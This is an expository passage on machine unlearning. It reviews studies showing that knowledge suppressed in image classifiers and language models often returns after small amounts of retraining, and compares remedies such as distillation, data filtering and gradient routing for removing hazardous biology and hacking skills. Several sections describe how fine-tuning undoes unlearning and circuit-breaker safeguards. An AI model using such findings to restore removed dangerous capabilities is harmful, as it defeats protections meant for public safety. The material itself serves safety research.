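Networks trained without this restriction appear to do something similar. During random labelling, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero almost at once, while the probe's accuracy barely changed for the rest of the procedure. When Gao and colleagues applied the method to the last layer alone, which by design leaves every feature in place, the outputs scored slightly better than when they changed the whole network. Accuracy on the removed class was 0% in both cases, and accuracy on the other nine was 93.4% instead of 92.9%.

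As a remedy, they tied the last layer's weights to the class averages, so that the two could not point in different directions. This made forgetting harder. In the ten-class case, a network treated with random labelling still recognised 81% of the removed class. With another method, UNSIR, the same change cut the probe's accuracy to 31%, but the network still named 13% of the removed pictures correctly.

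Gao and colleagues treat a probe score below the retrained network's as an improvement. Worse features do help if the aim is to make a model bad at a dangerous subject. But unlearning is usually defined as matching a network that never saw the class. That network would score 77%, so 31% is too low.

### A block at the entrance or at the exit

In both fields, a memory that no longer shows in behaviour may still be there, but the reasons it doesn't show are different. In Ryan's amnesic mice, the sight of the box no longer seems to activate the engram cells well enough, but once light activates them, the rest of the path to freezing works normally. In the unlearned classifiers, the picture still produces the right features, but the last layer turns them into the wrong answer.

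Unlearning methods usually train a network to change its outputs, whereas the mice's synapses did not weaken to meet any such objective. Changing the last step is often the easiest way to change the outputs. A method with a different objective might change the features too, as tying the weights to the class averages did, so this kind of suppression is partly a result of the objectives engineers choose.

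Stimulating cells with light is also a more direct test than using a probe. The light adds no information about the box or the shock, and mice that were never shocked do not freeze when it is on. A probe is trained on labelled pictures, which add new information, so it can succeed even on a network that never learned the class. However, engineers can retrain a network without the class to measure how often a probe succeeds when there is no memory to find. Neuroscientists can only approximate this comparison by using other, untrained animals.

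Knowledge can be hidden without being removed even if memories don't share connections. If a classifier kept each class in its own set of units, flipping the last layer's weights would still hide a class without removing it. Superposed storage may explain why erasing a class's features would damage other knowledge, but a method that never changes those features fails simply because it leaves them in place.

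## Why relearning part of the material can bring back the rest

People who have forgotten most of a language sometimes find that relearning a few of its words brings back others they have not restudied. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) use the title's phrase for this effect, in which relearning some forgotten items also restores the rest or part of it. The items that return must have left some trace. Stone and Jupp also proved that, under certain conditions, distributed storage produces free-lunch learning. The effect may therefore explain why the way a language model stores knowledge makes that knowledge hard to remove.

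### Scrambled keyboards and forgotten words

In 2001 Stone, Hunkin and Hornby asked people to learn the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After forgetting part of the layout, the participants relearned some of the letters, and their memory for the others improved too. Stone and Jupp report that learning new material produced less recovery than relearning old material, so practice alone does not explain the whole effect.

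Not every experiment supports this effect. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, compared two types of memory models. Models that learn by reducing their errors on a whole set of items, as language models do, predict that relearning some items will help recall of the rest. Models that add each item to the store separately, like Hebb's simple sum, predict that relearning some items will harm recall of the rest. In a Hebbian network, for example, strengthening some items adds to the crosstalk that disturbs the others. Atkins also reported a new study of human memory, which broadly supported the additive models.

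Psychologists have also long known that showing people part of a list they have learned can make them recall less of the rest. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, mention an exception. When people had learned a row of words, seeing some of the words in their original positions helped them recall the others more than seeing them in different positions did. The keyboard task may have shown a benefit because it also depends on position.

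Some of the clearest human cases come from people with brain damage. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describes EE, a postal worker who had trouble connecting written words to their meanings after a fall. Max Coltheart and Sally Byng chose 24 words containing "ough", such as "cough" and "bough", and taught him 12 of them using pictures. Afterwards he read all 12 taught words correctly, up from four, and seven of the untaught words, up from one. In a second study with 54 words, his accuracy on the untaught half rose from 44% to 85%. His reading had been stable before the therapy, so the improvement was probably not just natural recovery. But other patients improved only on the words they practised.

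### Sharpening a blurred network

Hinton and Sejnowski first described free-lunch learning in an artificial network in 1986. Hinton and Plaut analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 random pairs of patterns, then on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the original 100. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, or even on only ten, the rest at first improved almost as much as the retrained pairs.

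Hinton and Plaut compared this to correcting a camera that has gone out of focus. Suppose a photographer has a sharp picture of a scene and takes a blurred one of the same scene. Comparing the two can show how the camera blurs, and because the same fault affects all its pictures, the same correction will sharpen the others.

How far the correction carries over depends on how similar the cues are. The inputs in this network were all 0 or 1, so two random cues usually had many active units in common. For a simpler network without hidden units, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a small amount of retraining on one item would improve another by an average of a quarter as much. If 50 items are retrained together, each benefits fully from its own retraining and by a quarter from each of the other 49. An item outside the group gets a quarter from all 50, so its improvement relative to theirs is:

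$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94$$

This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network. It would if the inputs were equally likely to be positive or negative, because such random cues become nearly orthogonal as the number of inputs grows. The expected transfer from one item to another would then shrink in inverse proportion to that number.

Hinton and Plaut predicted that people would show the effect too, but gave two reasons why an experiment might not detect it. With enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, so relearning some items does less to restore the others. Freshly relearned answers might also come to mind so readily that they block the others.

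Even training on unrelated material can improve recall a little. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a similar network on 100 pairs, damaged its memory by teaching it five new ones, and then taught it another five. After one pass through the last five, recall of the original 100 had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs, but by the sixth pass fewer than half the runs were still ahead. When they instead damaged the memory by adding random noise to the weights, 65.3% of runs improved at first, and more than half were still better after 50 passes.

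The explanation is geometric. We can treat the network's weights as the coordinates of a point, and suppose that forgetting has moved this point away from its original position. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The original weights, the weights after forgetting and the weights for the new task therefore form a triangle that is nearly right-angled at the original weights. Training moves the point along the longest side, towards the weights for the new task, and this at first brings it closer to the original weights too.

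In a large network, this makes some improvement very likely, but not a big one. If the new task's weights are ten times as far from the original as the forgetful network is, the point gets at most 0.5% closer to the original. Harvey and Stone counted how often performance on the old task improved, not how much it improved.

### How much returns after random drift

The two-item network used earlier has the cues x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both should produce an output of 1. Training on both gives the weights (1, 0.5). If these weights drift to (1.5, 0.5), the output for item 1 rises to 1.5, a squared error of 0.25, and the output for item 2 rises to 1.3.

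Relearning only item 2 multiplies its cue by its error of 0.3 and subtracts the result from the weights, which become (1.32, 0.26). The output for item 2 is then exactly right again. The output for item 1 also falls, to 1.32, which reduces its squared error to 0.10 even though the network was not retrained on item 1.

After other drifts, relearning item 2 makes item 1 worse. If the weights drift to (1, 1), item 1 still gives the right answer, but relearning item 2 moves the weights to (0.76, 0.68) and gives item 1 a squared error of 0.06. For these two cues, relearning item 2 improves item 1 after about 61% of the possible directions of drift. Averaged over all directions, it removes 36% of item 1's squared error, a fraction equal to the square of the dot product between the two cues. If the cues were orthogonal, it would remove none.

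Stone and Jupp proved that improvement is always more likely than harm in a linear network, provided that the drift is equally likely in every direction and the network has at least as many weights as items. The proof pairs each drift with its mirror image. Whenever one drift leads to harm, its mirror image leads to an improvement at least as large. All the weights that give the right output for item 2 lie on a line, and the mirror image of the harmful drift to (1, 1) across this line is (0.52, 0.36), which is just as far from the original weights. Relearning item 2 from there also leads to (0.76, 0.68), but this time it cuts item 1's squared error from 0.23 to 0.06.

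They also calculated how much improvement to expect. Each relearned item fixes one combination of the weights. If a network has n weights and relearns n₂ items, it undoes the drift in n₂ independent directions and leaves it alone in the rest. Random drift is spread evenly over all n directions, so on average relearning removes a fraction n₂/n of its squared length. The other items have random cues, so their squared error falls by the same fraction on average. If δ is the total fall in squared error on the n₁ items that the network did not relearn, then:

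$$\frac{E[\delta]}{n_1} = \frac{n_2}{n}$$

This assumes that the drift has length 1 and each input has variance 1, so the expected squared error per item is 1 before relearning. A larger drift increases the error and the recovery by the same factor, so the fraction recovered stays the same.

In a network with 100 weights that learned 100 items, relearning 90 of them removes an average of 90% of the error on the other ten. With 1,000 weights, relearning the same 90 items removes only 9%. Stone and Jupp suggest that brains might therefore benefit from pruning unused synapses.

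Stone and Jupp emphasise that this differs from generalisation. Their items are random, so the relearned ones contain no information about the answers for the others. The benefit exists only because the network had once learned them all. As in the keyboard experiment, learning new items instead of relearning old ones leads to less recovery.

### Weights that shrink

The result depends on how the network forgets. In their 2008 paper, Stone and Jupp replaced random drift with decay, in which all the weights shrink towards zero by the same factor. They proved that with this kind of forgetting, relearning some items makes the others worse on average.

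Suppose the weights (1, 0.5) shrink by half, to (0.5, 0.25), so both outputs fall to 0.5. Relearning item 2 changes the weights to (0.8, 0.65) and reduces item 1's squared error from 0.25 to 0.04. Relearning still helps here, but only because both items have the same target. If item 1's target had been −1, the original weights would have been (−1, 2). Shrinking them by half and relearning item 2 gives (−0.2, 1.4), which raises item 1's squared error from 0.25 to 0.64. If item 1's target is equally likely to be 1 or −1, relearning item 2 raises item 1's average squared error from 0.25 to 0.34.

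Distributed storage is therefore not enough to produce free-lunch learning, since both networks store their items in the same way. Relearning's effect also depends on how forgetting changed the weights. Nobody knows whether ordinary forgetting in the brain comes from synapses weakening or from drift, the buildup of small random changes, so the theory can't be used to make a firm prediction about people. Stone and Jupp speculate that evolution might have favoured drift because it benefits memory, although stronger synapses would use more energy.

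### Relearning tests on language models

Most unlearning methods for language models are neither random drift nor decay, since they push the model's outputs in a chosen direction. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested what such methods leave behind, starting from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have led to different weights. An unlearning method has removed the fact completely only if the weights it produces would be no different, except by chance, whichever year was true:

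$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a relearning test. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, then retrained it on 628 of the facts they had tried to remove and tested it on 157 others. One set of facts consisted of major twentieth-century events and their years. Learning the year of one event reveals little about the year of another, so if the model had lost all of these facts, retraining it on some should have done little to improve its answers about the rest.

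Retraining restored at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in its original training, whichever method Deeb and Roger had used to remove them. A model that only guessed would still have answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, because they were multiple-choice with four options, but most of the knowledge had evidently survived.

Llama's developers had already trained it on these facts, so there was no version of the model that hadn't learned them for comparison. Deeb and Roger therefore also invented names and birth years, taught them to the model, and tried to remove them. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% on the relearning test, not much better than guessing.

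With the invented birthdays, recovery after two of the three methods was below 35%, close to the level of guessing. Recovery was high only after RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the chosen material. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, tests that try to remove newly added facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

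*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead measures how quickly a model relearns the forgotten material itself. This is simpler, but Deeb and Roger warn that it is hard to say how fast is too fast. Some methods are also designed to slow further training without removing anything. When Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, they searched thoroughly for suitable training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they did by training the original model.

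### The shape of a question

Relearning can also work with material from outside the forget set. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this with TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors. They made a language model forget ten of the 200 authors and then tested whether it could still give those authors' full names.

One way of retraining the model used other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, and these often contained the missing name. Another used questions that asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. These questions shared only their wording with the test, yet they consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, they restored names within a few steps of retraining, while the questions about the forgotten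 authors restored none.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, concluded that recovery depends mainly on whether the new material is about the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR trained some models for more steps than others. With equal training, most of the advantage of related material disappeared. In one test about Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored answers about as well as passages about the books.

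They argue that the filler worked because it resembled the forgotten material in surface form about as closely as the relevant passages did. They measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, which is a crude way to measure sentence structure. The unlearning may also have been so fragile that almost any further training would undo it.

The results on authors are more convincing, because a model that had lost an unusual invented name would be very unlikely to produce it exactly. Yoon and colleagues also found that training on similarly worded questions changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions. When they rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, retraining on similarly worded questions restored much less.

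This suggests that the original procedure had mainly taught the model not to answer questions worded a certain way. Training the model to answer such questions about anyone could then undo the procedure's effect. When the wording varied, a single change could no longer suppress all the answers.

### Pictures that return without being shown

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) found an even more striking recovery in image classifiers, where they could train a proper comparison model. They tried to remove 500 pictures of aeroplanes from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can usually recognise an ordinary picture of an aeroplane even if it wasn't trained on that picture.

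After unlearning, the network classified about half of the removed pictures correctly, the same as a network trained from scratch without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained both networks further on the retain set, which contained none of the removed pictures. With several unlearning methods, the unlearned network's accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the network trained from scratch stayed at about 50%.

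The best predictor of recovery was how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values. Methods that moved them less generally allowed more recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested networks whose weights were a mixture of the original and unlearned ones. For the methods vulnerable to relearning, accuracy stayed high whatever the proportions of the mixture. When they mixed the original network with one retrained from scratch, some proportions performed poorly.

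They used this result to design more resistant methods. One added random noise to every weight and then trained the network on the retain set. Another pushed the weights away from their original values while preserving performance on the retain set. Both allowed much less recovery, but they made the network somewhat less accurate on new pictures.

### Generalisation

The model might recover the missing answers by inferring them from the material used to retrain it. In the two-item network, training only to push item 1's output to 0 left the weights at (0, 0.5). Further training on item 2 alone changes them to (0.36, 0.98), which raises the output for item 1 from 0 to 0.36. But a network that has only ever learned item 2 outputs 0.6 for item 1, so the rise does not show that anything specific to item 1 survived.

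The retrained network in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment rules out this explanation, since it had the same retain set and did not improve. Deeb and Roger's control makes the explanation unlikely for the invented birthdays. It is also unlikely for an invented author's name, which is almost impossible to work out. It is harder to rule out for broad skills such as programming. Deeb and Roger note that their test does not work for these, because practising one part of a skill can teach another.

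### Why random drift cannot explain it

Stone and Jupp's formula predicts only a tiny recovery for a large model. With eight billion weights and 628 relearned facts, n₂/n is less than one ten-millionth. Each fact involves several words and might fix more than one combination of weights, but even with a thousand combinations per fact, the prediction would be below 0.01%. The formula describes a linear network, so it is only a rough guide to a language model, but the observed recovery is thousands of times larger than even this higher prediction.

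Part of the gap could come from measuring accuracy instead of error. An answer changes from wrong to right when the output crosses a threshold, and unlearning may have stopped once the output fell just below it. A very small improvement could then restore many answers. But random drift could explain the results this way only if the outputs for most of the facts were very close to the threshold.

The effect of deliberately adding noise is stronger evidence. The classifier that Siddiqui and colleagues used most, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, and the retain set has 49,500 pictures. Even if each picture fixed ten combinations of weights, one for each class, training on the retain set would undo less than 5% of a random drift. Consistent with this estimate, adding random noise made the removed pictures harder to recover. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence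 Delay* also reports that noise made recovery harder. Random drift therefore seems more like a remedy for incomplete unlearning than its cause.

In Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, some older methods resisted recovery better than others. Two of these penalise large weights, which tends to shrink them. This fits the 2008 result that relearning does not help after decay. But both methods also moved the weights further from their original values than the vulnerable methods did, so the experiment does not show which change caused the resistance.

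### A shared way of forgetting

A better explanation for large recoveries is that unlearning changes many items in the same way. Suppose it lowers the output for every item by the same amount, and the cues have length 1 and a dot product of s with one another. If the network then relearns k of the items with the smallest possible change to its weights, the fraction of the error that remains on each of the others is:

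$$\frac{1-s}{1+(k-1)s}$$

This formula does not include the number of weights. The table compares it with random drift in a network with a million weights, using a fairly small overlap of s = 0.1.

| Items relearned | Squared error removed from each other item after a shared change | After random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 78% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% |

Relearning an item changes the weights partly in a direction that all the cues share, and these shared changes add up across items. The changes specific to each item point in different directions and have little effect on the other items. Hinton and Plaut's calculation of 0.94 uses the same arithmetic, with an average transfer of 0.25 in place of s.

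There are good reasons to expect unlearning to act this way. In a linear network, the delta rule changes the weights only by multiples of the cues it trains on. A forget set of a few hundred items can therefore move the weights in at most a few hundred directions, however many weights there are. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) used a linear analysis to study unlearning with random labels, and found that it disturbs other items according to how much they overlap with the deleted ones. The unlearning objective also tends to push all the outputs the same way, for example towards not giving a name.

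A 1992 experiment by Plaut supports the same idea. Plaut trained a network to produce the meanings of 40 written words, cut some of its connections until it got only about 20% right, and then retrained it on half of the words. Accuracy on the other half rose to 68% when the cuts were among connections that refined a word's meaning, but did not improve when they were near the input, where the network received the spelling.

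Both networks had distributed storage, but they were damaged in different places. In one, the damaged connections refined the meanings of words. Words with similar meanings need similar refinement, so relearning some words helps with others. In the other network, the damage was near the input, where the connections process spelling. Words with similar spellings need not have similar meanings, so the corrections for different words had little in common. Plaut suggested that this difference could explain why some patients, like EE, improve on words they have not practised while others do not.

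A shared change also explains why similarly worded questions worked in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, but it does not fully explain why training on the retain set alone brought back aeroplanes. According to *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, further training on the retain set can make a linear network match the retrained one on that set but leave some of the disturbance along the directions of the deleted examples. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment, however, accuracy on the deleted pictures recovered almost completely.

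The closeness of the weights probably helps, because they need only a small correction. But closeness alone does not explain why training on other pictures moves the weights in the right direction. One possibility is that the original weights fitted the retain set especially well, so training on it moved the network back towards them. Consistent with this, Siddiqui and colleagues found less recovery when they replaced the retain set with similar pictures that the network had never trained on.

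### Recovery without shared storage

Stone and Jupp proved that distributed storage leads to free-lunch learning, but the effect can also occur without distributed storage. Suppose a network stored each fact in its own connection but sent every answer out through one shared connection. Setting the shared connection to zero would hide all the facts, and retraining on a single fact would restore them all if it adjusted only that connection.

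The same thing can happen in a real language model even if it has no single switch of this kind. The model could learn a general tendency not to answer a group of questions, and retraining could reverse that tendency. Deeb and Roger designed their test to detect this kind of shared hiding. They acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, relearning some facts might not reveal the others, so a model could pass a relearning test while still containing all the facts.

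The researchers also tried to make a model hide facts individually. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to forget some birthdays and keep others. The first half did not change during unlearning, so the knowledge stored there must have survived. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Even fairly selective forgetting seems to have relied on changes shared across the facts.

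If superposed storage were the main obstacle, unlearning should work much better when the engineer does not mind damaging other knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this by making the unlearning stronger. With the historical events, accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of what it was supposed to forget. The same often happened when they removed the penalty for damaging other knowledge. The need to protect neighbouring memories cannot explain why the facts survived in these cases, because the procedure was no longer protecting those memories.

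## Removal by keeping knowledge out or apart

Most unlearning methods start from weights that already hold the unwanted knowledge and train them until the outputs look right. They may fail because they aim at the wrong outputs or because they start from the wrong weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by training a model to imitate ideal outputs.

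### The same answers from different weights

Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and chose Korean as the knowledge to remove. They trained another model of the same design on the English text alone. A perfect unlearning method, applied to the first model, should produce this English-only model.

Lee and colleagues then trained two more networks to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights, and both ended up matching those outputs almost exactly. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, however, the network that started with bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the knowledge to remove was multiplication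 and division.

Networks with the same outputs can differ like this when a signal passes through more than one weight. Suppose an input of 1 passes through weight a and then weight b, so the output is a × b. Two networks have to relearn an output of 1. Both have b = 0 and so output 0, but a is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Training changes b by the error times a, scaled here by a half. After one step, the first network has b = 0.5 and outputs 0.5, while the second has b = 0.05 and outputs 0.005. The first recovers a hundred times as much because its first weight is still large. Neither weight serves any other memory, so this difference doesn't depend on superposed storage.

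### Copying a model into a fresh one

Training a fresh network to imitate another's outputs is distillation, the one method after which Kodama and colleagues' small logical networks did not recover a missing clause. Nobody who needs to unlearn something has an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an imperfect one:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model, so that it stops showing the unwanted knowledge.
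2. Create a new network with random weights.
3. Train the new network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs on general text.

The new network learns only from those outputs, so it has no obvious way to pick up knowledge that no longer affects them. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. The distilled networks relearned the removed material much more slowly than the models they had copied, and some were almost as slow as a network trained from scratch without it.

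The result depends on how well the first step, unlearning, works. In arithmetic, the best unlearned model scored 80% on the problems it was supposed to keep and 1.3% on those it was supposed to forget. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations, produced a worse model to copy, which scored 62% and 6.8%, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

The main cost is training a whole new network. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repaired the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are:

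$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only random weights remain. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

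Shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked. In the two-weight example, setting α = 0.6 reduces a from 1 to 0.4, so the first step of relearning recovers only 0.08 instead of 0.5. The repair may increase a again if the retained material requires it, but then a retrained network would require it too.

The evidence from a standard model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, to remove knowledge related to weapons. The treated model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway to save money, so unlearning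 beforehand would add little cost for them.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

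The full filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The rest are flagged, and a small classifier then filters them. The two stages together take less than 1% of the computation used for training. But O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of one version. Elsewhere they discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

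They measured the result with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio, after removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This mattered because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the target material and no worse on unrelated subjects. On a version of the test that does not show the options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

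O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to what the filtered models knew about the target material, since they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge in a trained model by scrambling its activations on chosen subjects.

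Filtering does not prevent a model from learning the material later. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not many for someone who can already run a hundred, and that assembling good training text may be harder. Filtered models could also answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

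Replacing the missing facts with false ones did not help. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data, and the filtered models' test scores often went up. They suspect that even wrong documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Knowledge that grows back from its neighbours

A network can learn an item that was left out of its training data. In the two-item network, training only on item 2, with the cue (0.6, 0.8), gives an output of 0.6 for item 1, with the cue (1, 0). If a third item has the cue (0.8, −0.6) and an output of 0.5, training on items 2 and 3 gives the weights (1, 0.5). These produce exactly the right output of 1 for item 1, even though the network was never trained on it.

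This difficulty is separate from the problem of spread-out storage. A filing cabinet keeps each item on its own card, but removing the card for 7 × 8 achieves little if the reader can add 7 to the number on the card for 7 × 7. The same difficulty arises in any system that can work out a removed answer from what it retains, however it stores its knowledge.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model introduced by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, may be an example of keeping knowledge out. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data but kept material that teaches general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, only about a tenth lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the precautions. It still outperformed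 Moonshot's previous model.

Finding a vulnerability mostly requires understanding what a program does and noticing where it goes wrong. A model that programs well already has much of this skill, and Moonshot wanted to keep it. Facts about particular viruses are less likely to follow from the rest of biology. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as rudeness. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, since other researchers got mixed results when they filtered out toxic text.

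The Kimi result doesn't show how much of the hacking skill the model rebuilt. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material from mid-training, a late stage with more specialised text, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. If cyberattack material remained in the much larger first stage, the model could have learned some of the skill directly. Moonshot tested a practical skill in a very large model, while WMDP-Bio was used to test small models' knowledge of facts, so the two results don't show how much better filtering works for biology than for hacking.

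Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call such capabilities entangled. They give the example that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A narrow filter might leave the model enough to work out the rest, while a broad one would make it useless for biology. No method avoids this trade-off entirely, because when a capability follows from knowledge the model should keep, developers must either damage that knowledge or block the capability's use.

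### Knowledge in marked weights

Filtering also requires identifying the unwanted documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents only by flagging more harmless documents than hazardous ones. An alternative is to train on all the text and control which weights can learn from each part of it.

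Ordinary training lets every example change any weight. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which blocks some of those changes so that chosen examples mostly affect a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part after training should remove what it learned.

Its effects reach beyond the chosen examples. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one of the numbers that pass between certain layers. Afterwards, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", an effect they call absorption, although they had not restricted how the model learned those words.

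Error-driven learning may explain this. Once the marked weights can predict part of a subject, other text on that subject produces smaller errors and leaves less for the remaining weights to learn. The same effect entangled the items in the two-item network, but here it helps gather related knowledge in the marked weights.

Absorption gives routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

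The damage to knowledge they wanted to keep was more obvious in a model with 700 million weights, which they trained to learn 20 words related to viruses in a marked region. Deleting the region raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They repaired the model with a little ordinary text and then retrained it on two of the biology documents. Its error was then still 0.18 above the original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

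Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but changes only the marked weights. Text labelled as wanted passes through with the marked weights set to zero, so the network learns to process it without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, the engineer permanently sets the marked weights to zero.

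They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of layers, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 units for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which draw on earlier words. They then measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to become as good at biology as one trained on everything.

| How they removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover it | Biology tokens used |
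|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and three related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking matched the stricter filter and kept more of what the model knew about medicine, chemistry and the environment, but it made training about 5% or 6% less efficient. It may resist relearning partly because it produces a slightly worse model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that were equally good at other subjects, its relearning curve eventually met that of the weaker filter.

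In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, very little knowledge of Spanish leaked into the unmarked weights. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But these models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error rather than dangerous skills.

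These experiments give more direct evidence than unlearning tests about whether shared storage makes removal hard, because they change how the network stores its knowledge. When training kept biology knowledge mostly separate, zeroing a small set of weights removed it about as well as filtering did. Cloud and colleagues cite work by Michelle Lo and colleagues, who deleted the units responsible for a concept in ordinary models and found that the models quickly relearned it. Separation during training therefore seems to make a difference, but developers must decide before training what they might want to remove.

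### Facts in a lookup table

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built a model with a separate store for familiar phrases and names it Engram, after the neuroscientists' term. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, designed it to save computation, since an ordinary model uses several layers just to recognise a common name. For each position in a text, the module works as follows:

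1. It takes the last few tokens and treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same.
2. Fixed formulas, called hash functions, turn this short sequence into row numbers in several large tables.
3. The module reads the list of numbers in each of those rows and joins the lists together.
4. It scales the result by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well it fits the context, and adds it to the model's activations.

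A model with 27 billion weights, some of them in such tables, outscored a model without tables that had the same number of weights and used the same amount of computation. The gain was 3.4 points on MMLU and 5.0 points on a set of reasoning tasks. In smaller trials, the best design gave the tables 20–25% of the weights that are idle at any one time. Giving them nearly all of those weights made the model worse, because a table cannot replace computation.

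The row numbers depend only on the text, so the tables don't have to be stored near the rest of the model. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory, and the model's speed fell by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes holding the tables in a shared pool of memory.

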